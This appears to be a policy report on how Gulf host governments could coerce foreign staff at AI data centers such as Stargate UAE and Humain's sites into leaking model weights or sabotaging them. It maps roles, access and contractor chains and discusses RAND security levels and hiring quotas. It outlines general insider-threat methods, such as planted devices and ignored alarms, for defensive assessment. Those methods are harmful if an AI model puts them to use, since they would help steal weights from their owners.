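# Host-state leverage over staff at AI data centers in the Gulf

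## What the risk is and where it arises

An AI data center houses the specialized chips that companies use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Gulf governments, above all those of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, are backing some of the largest such projects outside the United States, with American companies as partners and customers. The host state, meaning the country where a data center is located, decides who may live and work within its borders and who may leave. The foreign companies depend on staff who are subject to this power, and a government could use it to gain access to the models or the machines.

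In a hypothetical case, a foreign engineer works at a site in Abu Dhabi, and his wife's right to live in the country depends on his. When his residence permit comes up for renewal, an official asks him out for coffee. The official says that the renewal has run into difficulties and that his wife's may too, but that a small favor would help, such as a password, a copy of a file, or a door left unlocked on a certain night. The engineer, who has a lease and children in school, has a week to decide.

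### The coerced insider

If the engineer gives in, he becomes a coerced insider, a person with authorized access who misuses it because someone threatens them or people close to them. Nonviolent threats, such as the loss of a permit, a job or the right to travel, can be enough, and a state can carry out each of these through offices that routinely handle such matters.

Employers try to spot workers who might betray them for money or ideology by asking about debts and sympathies. This vetting does little against coercion, since a loyal and solvent worker can still have a family on a visa. Any foreign intelligence service can offer money to an engineer in Abu Dhabi, but only the UAE can put pressure on him by refusing to renew his permit.

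An approach may combine bribery and coercion. A workable test for coercion is whether refusing would leave the worker worse off than if nobody had approached him. By this test, offering him a long-term visa that he had no claim to is a bribe, while threatening to block a renewal he would otherwise have received is coercion, even if the official puts it politely.

Under ordinary legal compulsion, a court or regulator serves an order on the company, whose lawyers can contest it, narrow it, or, where the law allows, warn the customer or the company's home government. The company can also refuse and accept the consequences. When an insider is coerced, the company has none of these choices because it does not know about the coercion. The distinction is less clear when an official serves a formal order on an individual employee and forbids him to tell his employer. Such an order may be lawful locally,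 but it has the same effect on the company's security as a threat, so it makes sense to plan for the two together.

Many AI workers in the UAE are exposed to this kind of pressure. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that only around 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent studied in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia. Place of study is a rough proxy for nationality, but the estimate suggests that most people with relevant skills came from abroad and need permission to stay.

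### What a state could want from a worker

The most valuable thing in the data center is the file containing a model's weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies it can run the model, given suitable chips and software. Developers seldom publish the size of their leading models, but a model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. A portable drive can hold that much, and a connection of one gigabit per second would transfer it in about four and a half hours.

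A stolen copy of a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training and gives him control over the model that no paying customer has. Oracle chairman Larry Ellison has said that the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus will have enough capacity to connect every UAE government agency to the world's most advanced models. A connected agency can query a model, but the developer sets the terms, can monitor for misuse and can close the account. If the government had its own copy of the weights, it could train away the model's refusals, run it in secret, search it for weaknesses or give it to a third country, and the developer could not recall the copy.

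The value of stolen weights has limits. They come without the training data, code and research staff that produced them, so they do not by themselves enable anyone to build the next model, and they lose value as newer models appear. Using them also requires a good deal of computing power, though this is less of an obstacle in the Gulf than in most places because companies close to the state are buying the chips.

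Stealing weights takes deep access that most data center workers don't have, but a host state could still benefit from asking them for smaller favors. A worker could tamper with a system by attaching a device to a server or changing software so that a model answers differently on chosen subjects. He could report which companies or ministries rent machines, when they use them and, in some jobs, what they store there. He could sabotage the cooling or the power. He could also ignore something he should act on, as when a guard fails to log a visitor or a technician dismisses an alarm as a fault. This last favor is probably the easiest to extract, because it takes no skill, leaves little trace and lets the worker tell himself that he did nothing.

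### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out that two Emirati projects are often confused. The UAE–US AI Campus is the full planned site, which covers about 26 square kilometers near Abu Dhabi and has room for up to 5 gigawatts of data centers. Stargate UAE is its first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster. Everything beyond that phase is still only planned.

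G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project, and its unit Khazna Data Centers is building the data centers. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. When the partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, they named OpenAI and Oracle as its operators, the companies that run the computing equipment. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), an entry in the research group's data center directory, lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

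The president's national security adviser therefore controls the landlord and probably the owner of the machines. The state hardly needs to threaten anyone to learn the floor plan or get a technician into the plant room, because a company under the adviser's control can arrange both. But G42's position does not automatically let the state see what OpenAI keeps inside the machines, and the operators' employees would be the obvious people to pressure for that.

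Construction progress is less certain than the announcements suggest. In August 2026, Greg Jasmin, chief commercial officer of the campus's builder, Khazna, told Khaleej Times that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed, with installation under way inside, and that Khazna would hand over capacity to customers by the end of the year (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). An earlier and rather promotional Khaleej Times article, *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), had put completion of the first phase in the third quarter. At the end of October, The National still described the first 200 megawatts as due in 2026 and called progress unclear.

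Epoch AI's entry, updated on November 18, 2026, lists the site as under construction, with no working compute. It projects that the first two buildings will be running by December 1, with 200 megawatts and computing power equal to about 253,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that the full gigawatt will follow in January 2028. However, the projection relies on satellite images from November 2025, so it can't show whether the opening is on time. Even finished buildings may not have all their chips. Just Security notes that only a first batch had reached G42 by July 2026, when the United States lifted its licensing requirement for such exports to the UAE.

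The rest of the campus may not be built on one site. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the project would now probably become a network of data centers spread across the country, some of them underground, and two said that officials were considering putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the specifics under continuous review. Dispersal would protect the machines from missiles, but The National notes that every extra site needs its own power connection and cooling. Each site would presumably also need its own guards and technicians, so more people would have physical access that someone might want to exploit.

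### Humain and the Saudi sites

Saudi Arabia has concentrated its AI plans in Humain, a company owned by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain. As in Abu Dhabi, the people who govern the country have very close ties to the company that sells the computing power.

Humain's largest announced site is a campus at Oxagon, the industrial district of the planned city of Neom. Humain is developing it with DataVolt, a digital-infrastructure firm that will own and operate the site, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Work began in September 2026, and 100 of the first phase's planned 360 megawatts are under construction. Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 of those megawatts. Operations are due to start in the fourth quarter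 of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*.

Humain plans to install some machines sooner, with about 6,000 Nvidia chips for its own cloud service in the last quarter of 2026 and some 21,000 more from mid-2027. It has set aside 50 megawatts of the later batch for an American customer, which The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. Humain's machines may hold weights worth stealing within a year or so if that customer develops leading models, but probably will not if it is a bank or a retailer.

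Humain is targeting 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, according to EnterpriseAM, and more than 6 by 2034, far more than it has built so far. Just Security reports that the company received at least some advanced chips in December 2025 and that some government services were reportedly using them. It also reports that Humain's executives offered few specifics when a Saudi podcast pressed them in May.

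### American cloud regions and the Iranian strikes

American companies also run their own data centers in the Gulf. They group them into regions, each serving customers in one area, and divide each region into availability zones, which are clusters meant to keep running if another zone fails. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google all have cloud infrastructure in the UAE, and AWS also had a region in Bahrain. Because these operators are foreign companies with no Gulf prince at their head, the host state has fewer ways to gain access quietly through the owner, so pressure on staff would be more useful to it.

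The Saudi cloud regions planned by Microsoft and AWS had not yet opened in late 2026. Microsoft announced that its region would open in November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft to Make Its Saudi Arabia Datacenter Region Available in November* (2026). On November 28, a software company's blog post, آيفينيكس's *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026), still described it as coming "soon", which is weak evidence but the latest. AWS plans to open a $5.3 billion Saudi region with three zones in December, according to the Russian trade publication ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026).

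War has meanwhile disabled some of the Gulf's existing data centers. In February 2026 fighting began between Iran on one side and the United States and Israel on the other, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. In April disruption to a second Bahraini zone took AWS's entire Bahrain region offline. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed.

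By September AWS had given up on restoring access to its Bahrain region and one of its three zones in the UAE, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere in time. Others permanently lost data, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). AWS has promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

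The Abu Dhabi campus has so far fared better. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, and in October a former commander of the Revolutionary Guard warned that AI facilities across the region could be attacked if the fighting resumed. Jasmin says that all of Khazna's existing data centers kept running through the conflict.

Since the strikes, Emirati planners have been adding interceptors and jamming equipment to the campus design, which will give the host state's security forces an ongoing, legitimate reason to be around the site and to know its layout and who works there. That need not lead to coercion, but it would make an approach to a worker easier to arrange and harder for the employer to notice.

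### Which sites hold frontier weights

The stakes depend more on what a site holds than on its size. Theft of the weights of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, would do the most lasting harm. A site that trains such a model must hold its weights, and so must a site that only runs the finished model for users, because the chips need the weights to produce an answer. A developer that trains only in Texas but serves Gulf customers from Abu Dhabi has therefore still put a copy of the weights within the host state's reach.

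Stargate UAE is the clearest candidate, since OpenAI is its intended user. If its redesign disperses the campus, the chips would be used more for running models than for training them, because large training runs work best when chips sit close together. That would do little to reduce the risk, since each site that runs a frontier model needs its own copy of the weights.

The other sites are harder to classify. Just Security observes that many of the Gulf's newer AI deals apply existing technology in banking or the oil industry and do not try to advance the frontier. A cloud region may hold a leading model if the provider chooses to serve it from there, and otherwise holds ordinary customer records. Those records can still be sensitive. The AWS outages in March, for example, disrupted some banking operations. If a site holds no frontier model, a coerced technician there could not leak one,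 but could still expose a bank's clients or a dissident's files, which would be serious for the people concerned.

### Whether it has already happened

Public evidence does not settle whether a Gulf government has already coerced a worker at an AI data center. The Reuters report on the redesigned campus, Just Security's analysis and Epoch AI's entry on Stargate UAE describe no such case. That is weak evidence that none has occurred, because all three deal with construction, chips and war damage, and a case would be more likely to surface in a court file or a former employee's account. Successful coercion is also hard to detect from outside. The worker, who has broken his contract and perhaps the law, and the official both have strong reasons to keep quiet, and the company may never find out. Stargate UAE, the most tempting target, had no machines running as late as November 2026, according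 to Epoch AI's listing, so there has been little time for evidence to accumulate.

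## Which workers and contractors can reach the models

Stargate UAE's first two buildings will need guards, technicians and engineers from the day they open, but most of these people will have no means of copying a model's weights. An assessment of coercion therefore starts with a list of roles, because threatening a system administrator could expose the operator to very different losses than threatening a cleaner.

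Each role has a physical reach, which is the rooms a person can enter and the machines they can touch, and a system reach, which is what they can do through a computer account. The most important accounts have privileged access, which is the right to change systems, read protected data or grant access to others. The table below describes common arrangements at large data centers. Sites differ, so an assessor should use the site's badge system and account records to correct each entry.

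| Role | Physical reach | System reach | Usual employer | Worst one person could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction crews | Unfinished buildings, sometimes areas next to running halls | None | Building contractor or labor supplier | Hide a device in a wall or cable route before the machines arrive |
| Power and cooling technicians | Plant rooms, sometimes machine halls | Building controls | Facilities firm or owner | Shut down a hall |
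| Guards | Gates, corridors, hall doors | Cameras and visitor log | Guard company | Admit an intruder and leave no record |
| Cleaners | Offices and corridors, sometimes machine halls | None | Facilities firm or labor supplier | Plug in a device that someone else supplied |
| Server and drive technicians | The inside of the machines | Diagnostic tools | Operator or equipment maker | Remove a drive or fit a device inside a server |
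| Network engineers | Network rooms and cabling | Routers, switches and firewalls | Operator | Open a hidden path for data to leave the site |
| Platform administrators | Often none, since many work remotely | Privileged access to the systems that run the models | Operator or model developer | Copy the weights, if the system demands no second approval |
| Security staff | Control room and most other areas | Badges, alarms and logs | Operator or specialist contractor | Issue a false badge, silence an alarm, delete the record |
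| Local managers | Most areas | Rosters, contracts and visitor approvals | Operator or owner | Place a chosen person on a chosen shift |

Only the platform administrator can take the weights without help. A technician who steals a drive will usually find its contents encrypted. But the American research organization RAND (2024) warned in a study of how to protect model weights that encryption alone won't stop someone with physical access, who can install a device that waits for a legitimate user to unlock the system. At the time, a USB cable with a hidden chip that gave an outsider full control of a computer cost $180.

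Planting such a device takes no technical skill. In one of RAND's examples, attackers posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and attached keyloggers, which record what people type, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A cleaner acting alone probably couldn't build the device or use what it collected. A state intelligence service could do both, so people in the table's lower-level jobs become more valuable recruits when a government is behind the approach. Two small favors can also combine into a serious breach, for instance if a guard admits a stranger and someone in the control room ignores the alarm.

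Building equipment can also offer a way into the network. Hackers who stole the financial details of 110 million customers of the American retailer Target got in through its heating and cooling system. A cooling technician in Abu Dhabi might therefore be able to reach the models as well as sabotage the site, but only if the operator has failed to separate the building controls from the network that carries the models.

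### The contractor chain

The operator of a data center employs only some of the people who work in it. The building's owner may hire a facilities firm to keep the power and cooling running, and that firm may get cleaners and extra workers from a labor supplier. A separate company may guard the gates. At Stargate UAE, the companies at the top of this chain, including Khazna, G42, OpenAI and Oracle, are publicly known, but the firms lower down will matter just as much to an assessor.

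The operator loses some knowledge at every link:

- The owner promises the operator a certain amount of power and cooling. The operator sees how well the plant performs, but it may never see the personnel files of the people who run it.
- The facilities firm promises qualified staff. When someone falls ill it sends a substitute, and the operator may learn no more than a name and a trade.
- The labor supplier usually handles its workers' residence papers. If an official holds up a renewal, the supplier finds out, and it has no particular reason to tell a client two contracts away.
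- The guard company moves its people between sites. The guard who checks badges on Tuesday may not know which faces belong there.

An operator can know that a licensed electrician is in the plant room without knowing whether he was there last month or who has talked to him since. Colleagues who know a worker help protect the site because they can notice changes in his behavior, but they are unlikely to notice a change in someone who arrived two weeks ago. RAND cites a U.S. Defense Department report which found that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest.

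Spies have exploited contractor chains before. Hackers based in China used a subcontractor's credential to enter the network of the U.S. government's personnel office and reach tens of millions of background-check records. According to a Yahoo News account that RAND cites, the attackers behind Stuxnet, the operation against Iran's nuclear program, set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz enrichment plant. A host state could pressure a real contractor that depends on it for licenses and government business, so it wouldn't need front companies.

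RAND recommends that any supplier whose staff, software or services could access sensitive material be as secure as the AI company itself. Few cleaning firms could meet that standard affordably. It would be cheaper to keep their workers out of the machine halls, or to let them in only when escorted by one of the operator's employees.

### Why the staff come from abroad

Citizens are a small minority of the UAE's residents, and employers have long recruited abroad for everything from construction to software. A new data center needs electricians, cooling engineers and network specialists faster than the country can train them. Saudi Arabia has many more citizens, but it also relies heavily on foreign labor, especially in construction and maintenance. Both countries have hiring quotas that push employers to hire more citizens.

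Many skilled workers have moved to the Gulf. The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026) cites Stanford University figures, based on LinkedIn data, that rank the UAE second in the world, behind Luxembourg, for net migration of AI professionals in 2025. For every 10,000 LinkedIn members in the UAE, 4.4 more AI professionals arrived than left, while the American figure was 1.22. BCG's *Global talent mobility is slowing and shifting* describes the UAE and Saudi Arabia as surging in a year when the number of highly skilled people moving between countries fell by 8.5 percent. Both sets of figures predate the war with Iran, which Just Security expects to make workers harder to attract and keep.

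Just Security reports an estimate that only around 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent studied in the country, compared with over 50 percent for Singapore, nearly 70 percent for the United States and over 90 percent for Israel. It credits the UAE figure to "one AI workforce report", which it doesn't name in the text.

The most likely origin is a series of data briefs from Interface, a European think tank, which measure the same thing. *Where is Europe's AI workforce coming from?* (2024) uses LinkedIn profiles to find the country where AI workers took their undergraduate degrees. It reports that Israel relies almost exclusively on its own talent, which fits the Israeli figure. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) does the same with profiles collected by the data company Revelio Labs and covers 84 countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Israel. Both briefs present their country breakdowns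 in interactive charts, and neither states the UAE's domestic share in its text, so the link remains an inference.

Interface states that the share of the UAE's AI workers who trained in India rose from 28.2 percent in April 2024 to 33.4 percent in September 2025. If the estimate that 15 percent trained locally is about right, those trained in India outnumber them by roughly two to one.

These numbers are weak evidence of who will work at the Abu Dhabi campus. They classify people by where they earned their first degree, so an Emirati who studied in Boston counts as foreign-trained, while an Indian citizen who grew up and studied in Dubai counts as local even though he needs a residence permit. The data also come from online professional profiles, which cover engineers much better than guards or pipefitters. At most, the 15 percent describes the pool from which an operator would hire platform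 administrators and some network engineers. For manual jobs, the long-standing pattern of Gulf employment is a better guide, and it also suggests a mostly foreign workforce, with Saudi guards the main exception.

### Guards and passes under state control

Private guard companies in the Gulf need government permission to operate. In the UAE, a 2006 federal law on private security companies puts the Interior Ministry in charge of licensing them, and individual guards also need official approval. In Saudi Arabia, the Interior Ministry licenses private guard companies, and the law reserves guard jobs for Saudi citizens. In either country, a data center operator may choose its guard company, but the company can't post a guard whom the authorities have refused.

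Many countries license guards in this way to keep criminals out of the work. Licensing also gives the host state a list of the guards and the power to end any guard's career by withdrawing his approval. A Saudi guard has no residence permit to lose, but the state could use his license to pressure him instead.

Host states can also control access to sensitive sites through passes. In Abu Dhabi, the Critical Infrastructure and Coastal Protection Authority, a state body, has long vetted people who work at oil and gas installations and issued their passes. In Saudi Arabia, the High Commission for Industrial Security sets protection rules for oil, power and other major industrial plants. Both systems developed around energy, and neither automatically covers data centers. The Iranian strikes have given the authorities good reason to class data centers as critical infrastructure, so an assessor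 should ask in writing whether they have done so for the site.

If staff need a pass to enter the data center, the operator needs to know who issues it, who can refuse it, and whether the state can admit its own people without the operator's consent. Refusals matter as much as admissions, because the pass office could choose who works in the control room, without threatening anybody, by turning down three candidates for a job and approving the fourth.

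An operator can't avoid state licensing, but it can keep a state-issued pass from opening every door. The outer gate can accept the state pass while the machine hall requires a separate badge, which the operator issues from a system it runs itself. The people to protect from state pressure are then the security staff who manage the inner badges.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's study, still a useful reference for judging how well a site protects its model weights, lists 38 ways to steal them. Five work through people or the organization itself: bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, gaining leverage over the company, and getting its leaders to approve access. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They disagreed widely about how feasible such methods were, but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

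RAND's account of extortion closely matches the Gulf case. An adversary can put pressure on a worker's friends and family. He can also create leverage by persuading the worker to do something small, such as copying one file, and then threatening to expose him unless he does more. The adversary doesn't have to say whom he works for. A technician in Riyadh might think he was helping a recruiter or a rival company and never learn that the request came from the government that issued his visa.

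The study defines five security levels (SL), according to the attacker that a system can probably stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals. Insiders are outside its scope, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking groups.
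- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it.

The study starts to limit how many people have access at SL3. No more than 100 people may run their own programs on the weights through a channel that restricts how much data comes out. No more than 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may make copies. These caps apply to the whole organization, so a Gulf site should account for only a fraction of each.

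SL3 also requires two locked or staffed barriers on every path from public space to the machines, frequent sweeps for intruders, and screening every six months for staff with sensitive access. The AI company or a high-end security firm should run physical security, not the building's owner. In Abu Dhabi that would rule out guards supplied by the landlord, Khazna.

A coerced technician doesn't fit neatly into these levels because he has the access of the lone insider at SL3, but the people directing him may have the tools and patience of the agencies at SL4 or SL5. RAND says most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign government working in secret. It warns that companies will find defense significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a record of using state power for domestic operations. A Gulf site that meets SL3's requirements may therefore be less secure than an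 identical site in Texas.

The study reports that on the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. The soldiers were seizing power, which no Gulf government needs to do, and their raids were conspicuous. But the raids show that physical barriers offer little protection against a host state's army.

The levels also summarize expert opinion, and nobody has tested them by experiment. The interviewees largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at higher levels. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is capped at the low tens of people, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The case for a low cap is stronger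 in the Gulf than for the general audience RAND had in mind, because each additional person with access gives the host state another household to pressure.

RAND presented the levels as guidance, and governments have been slow to adopt equivalent rules. New America, an American think tank, later found that policymakers had mostly treated AI data centers as ordinary data centers, with no separate cybersecurity requirements. In the Gulf, export licenses partly made up for this for a time. According to Just Security, the U.S. Commerce Department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the chip sales it approved in November 2025. The July 2026 rule removed those conditions for the UAE, which Just Security warns may make it harder to protect weights there. The number of people in Abu Dhabi who can reach a model now depends far more on decisions by OpenAI and its partners.

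### A worked example for 200 megawatts

The first two Stargate UAE buildings, at 100 megawatts each, serve as the example here. The headcounts below are plausible assumptions for a finished site of that size and do not come from Khazna, OpenAI or Oracle. They exclude construction crews, who could number in the thousands while the rest of the campus is built but should have no reason to enter a running data hall.

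An employee who works 48 hours a week for 46 weeks a year works about 2,200 hours. A post staffed day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, so it needs four people.

The number of server technicians depends on how often the machines break. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors would fill a 100-megawatt data center, so this one would hold about 70,000. If 5 percent of them need hands-on work each year, that is about ten jobs a day. Another thirty a day for cables, drives and power supplies would bring the total to forty. If each job takes an hour and a half, ten technicians could do the work, or twenty if they always work in pairs.

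| Role | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | 12 posts, day and night | 48 |
| Power and cooling technicians | 8 posts, day and night | 32 |
| Cleaners | Day shifts only | 20 |
| Server and drive technicians | 40 jobs a day, in pairs | 20 |
| Network engineers | 2 posts, day and night | 8 |
| Security staff | 2 posts, day and night | 8 |
| Local managers | Day shifts, with some on call | 8 |
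| Platform administrators | Most of the team works abroad | 4 |
| Total | | 148 |

Of these 148 people, only the four platform administrators could reach the weights through their own accounts. The 28 server technicians and network engineers could touch the machines or the data cables. The 16 security staff and managers could help an intruder by changing a badge, a log or a roster. The other 100 could disrupt the site, report on it or open a door, but they would need someone else to steal the weights.

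The result doesn't depend much on the size of the larger groups. Doubling the number of guards, for example, would raise the total but wouldn't give anyone else access to a model. The result depends most on the number of administrators in the country, which is a guess. If a developer had 20 people able to copy weights, the most that RAND's SL3 allows, and posted them all to Abu Dhabi, they would make up only about 12 percent of the site's staff. If it kept them all abroad, nobody at the site could copy the weights from their own account, and the state would have to work through the 28 people who handle the equipment.

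Such small numbers make protection practical, since an operator can get to know 48 people and their circumstances, which it could never do with a whole construction workforce. They also make the state's task simpler, because an agency that wanted the weights could study just four households. On a night shift, only two people would be watching the badges and alarms.

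## Hiring quotas for citizens in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The operator of the 148-person site can't choose its workers' nationalities freely because the UAE and Saudi Arabia both impose localization quotas, which are legal minimums for the number or share of jobs that go to citizens. Under Emiratization, the UAE sets a target for each firm's skilled jobs as a whole and lets the firm decide which of those jobs citizens do. Under Saudization, Saudi Arabia grades each firm on its overall share of citizens and also sets minimums for particular professions. This difference matters for security because a firm can meet an overall target by hiring citizens in its accounts department, but it can meet a minimum for engineers only by employing citizens as engineers.

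### How the UAE calculates its quota

A private firm in the UAE with 50 or more employees must raise the Emirati share of its skilled jobs by two percentage points a year, one point every six months, to reach 10 percent by the end of 2026. A firm with 500 skilled employees would then need 50 Emiratis in those jobs, according to Khaleej Times' *10% Emiratisation target* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the annual increase as one Emirati for every 50 skilled workers.

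A data center company with 200 skilled posts would have had to add four Emiratis a year from 2022 to 2026, for a total of 20. If it employs only 15, it must pay for the five it lacks. The 2026 charge is Dh10,000 a month for each unfilled post, according to Ahmed's *MoHRE warns UAE firms ahead of Emiratisation deadline*. Five unfilled posts therefore cost Dh600,000 a year, or about $163,000, which is little compared with what such a company spends on AI chips.

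The charge began at Dh6,000 a month in 2023 and rises by Dh1,000 a year, according to the UAE Government portal's *Emiratis employment in private sector*. The first payments were for targets that firms had missed in 2022, so the rate for 2025 targets was Dh9,000 a month, or Dh108,000 a year. Some publications still print older figures, including a Mondaq legal guide written for 2026, which gives Dh108,000.

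Smaller firms have a simpler rule. In 14 sectors, including information and communications, a company with 20 to 49 workers had to employ one Emirati by the end of 2024 and a second by the end of 2025. The rule could apply to a foreign operator that keeps only a few dozen people in the country.

The minimum wage for Emiratis in private firms rose to Dh6,000 a month, about $1,630, in January 2026. Since July 1, Emiratis paid less than this no longer count toward a firm's hiring target, and the labor ministry may suspend the firm's new work permits until it raises their pay, according to Mondaq.

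Firms that exceed their targets can get up to 80 percent off ministry fees and priority in government procurement. A company that hopes to sell computing power to ministries may care more about the procurement priority than about the fines. According to Ata's *Record milestone*, the ministry reported that about 95 percent of firms had met their targets for the first half of 2026 and that more than 190,000 Emiratis worked at some 32,000 private companies.

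The quota doesn't require any of these Emiratis to work near the machines. The ministry's definition of skilled work includes clerical and sales jobs as well as engineering, subject to conditions on education and pay. Khaleej Times found Emiratis working in debt collection, compliance, online merchandising and technology teams. The company with 200 skilled posts could employ its 20 Emiratis in finance, personnel, purchasing and customer relations, where they wouldn't need access to the machine hall.

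### Free zones and the Abu Dhabi campus

Companies licensed in free zones, which are business districts with their own licensing authorities, don't have to meet the quota. Yamalova (2026) explains in *Emiratization Not Applicable to Free Zone Companies* that the labor ministry, which runs Emiratization, governs only mainland companies. Baker McKenzie also says free-zone businesses are exempt.

It is unclear whether the UAE–US AI Campus has free-zone status. Even if it does, the exemption depends on which authority registers each employer. A free-zone operator might not have to employ any Emiratis, while a mainland facilities firm in the same building might have to employ ten. An assessor should therefore ask to see the license of every employer in the contractor chain.

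The exemption also covers only the legal quota. An operator could still promise in a lease or partnership agreement to hire and train Emiratis, including for technical jobs that the quota does not cover.

### Sham hiring

Some firms meet the target on paper by registering Emiratis who do no real work. The Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MoHRE) detected 377 such cases at 266 companies in the first half of 2026 (Al Amir, *UAE cracks down on 377 fake Emiratisation cases in first half*). It had announced 405 for the same period a year earlier (MoHRE, 2025). Between mid-2022 and May 2024, it caught 1,379 companies and 2,170 citizens (Khaleej Times, *Retention, not hiring, is the real test of Emiratisation success*, 2026).

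The 377 cases amount to about one for every 500 Emiratis in private firms. The ministry calls the practice limited, but its figures include only the cases it found.

The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Regulation No. (43) of 2025* (2025) sets fines of Dh20,000 to Dh100,000 for each sham employee. A firm that cuts its workforce or reclassifies jobs to shrink its target pays Dh100,000 the first time, Dh300,000 the second and Dh500,000 the third. The ministry can also refer the firm or the citizen to prosecutors. The citizen loses support from Nafis, the federal program that pays salary supplements and training costs for Emiratis in private firms. The firm must still pay for its missed target and drops to the lowest grade in the ministry's ranking, The National (2025) reported.

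At a data center, sham hiring would also create a security problem. Someone on the payroll who never comes to work may still have a valid badge or account, and colleagues would not know what normal use of it looks like. The company would also have committed an offense that an official could threaten to report. It can easily avoid both dangers by giving Emirati employees real work, as the policy requires.

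### After the 2026 deadline

The ministry's October 30 reminder to employers, reported in Gulf News' *UAE firms with 50 or more employees urged to meet Emiratisation targets*, covered only the December 31 deadline and gave no target for 2027. But the government has extended Nafis to 2040, so an operator would be unwise to expect the quota to disappear.

The next rules may look more closely at which jobs Emiratis do. Ghannam Al Mazrouei, who runs the council behind Nafis, told Gulf News that the extension reflected a shift from counting jobs to improving their quality and variety. Private healthcare employers must already meet half of their target with Emiratis in specialized roles, Ahmed reported in *UAE mandates more Emiratis in healthcare roles* in June 2026. If the government applied the same rule to data centers, the company with 200 skilled posts would need ten Emiratis in technical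 jobs and could no longer put all 20 in its offices.

According to Mondaq, a stricter 2026 law in Dubai requires companies that perform government services under contract to employ at least one Emirati for each foreigner, and gives them three years to adjust. The law doesn't apply in Abu Dhabi, but it could affect a cloud company that takes over work for a Dubai government department.

### Nitaqat, the Saudi grading system

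Saudi Arabia's general quota works through Nitaqat, a system that grades each firm by its share of Saudi staff. The grades run from red through three levels of green to platinum. A firm with a low grade can have trouble hiring foreigners or getting work permits, so even a company that needs mostly foreign specialists has to employ enough Saudis.

The required share of citizens depends on a firm's industry and size. In 2021, the Saudi Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development put information-technology firms with 100 to 199 workers in the red grade if fewer than 32 percent of their staff were Saudi. These firms reached medium green at 39 percent, high green at 49 percent and platinum at 67 percent.

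Those thresholds are out of date and only illustrate how the grading works. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that the ministry's 2026 guide merges industries into a single framework, with the required shares planned several years ahead. The new phase is meant to move more than 340,000 private-sector jobs to Saudis over three years, according to a legal guide to the program on Mondaq.

If the 148-person site were in Saudi Arabia and one company employed everyone there, the company would have needed 48 Saudi employees to avoid the red grade under the 2021 thresholds. The site has 48 guards, and Saudi law already reserves that job for citizens, so the company could have met the general quota with its guards, without hiring any Saudi engineers. In practice, the guards usually work for a separate firm and count toward that firm's grade, so the operator would have to hire Saudis for other jobs.

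### Saudi quotas by profession

Saudi Arabia also sets quotas for individual professions, and a firm must meet them even if it has a good Nitaqat grade. Three of these quotas matter most to a data center.

| Professions | Minimum Saudi share | In force from | Applies to firms with | Relevant jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 in engineering | 30% | June 30, 2026 | 5 or more covered workers | Electrical, electronics, mechanical and automation engineers |
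| 3 in project management | 70% | February 14, 2027 | 3 or more covered workers | Project directors, engineers and specialists |
| 94 for technicians | 35% | May 9, 2027 | 5 or more covered workers | Electrical, electronics and mechanical maintenance technicians |

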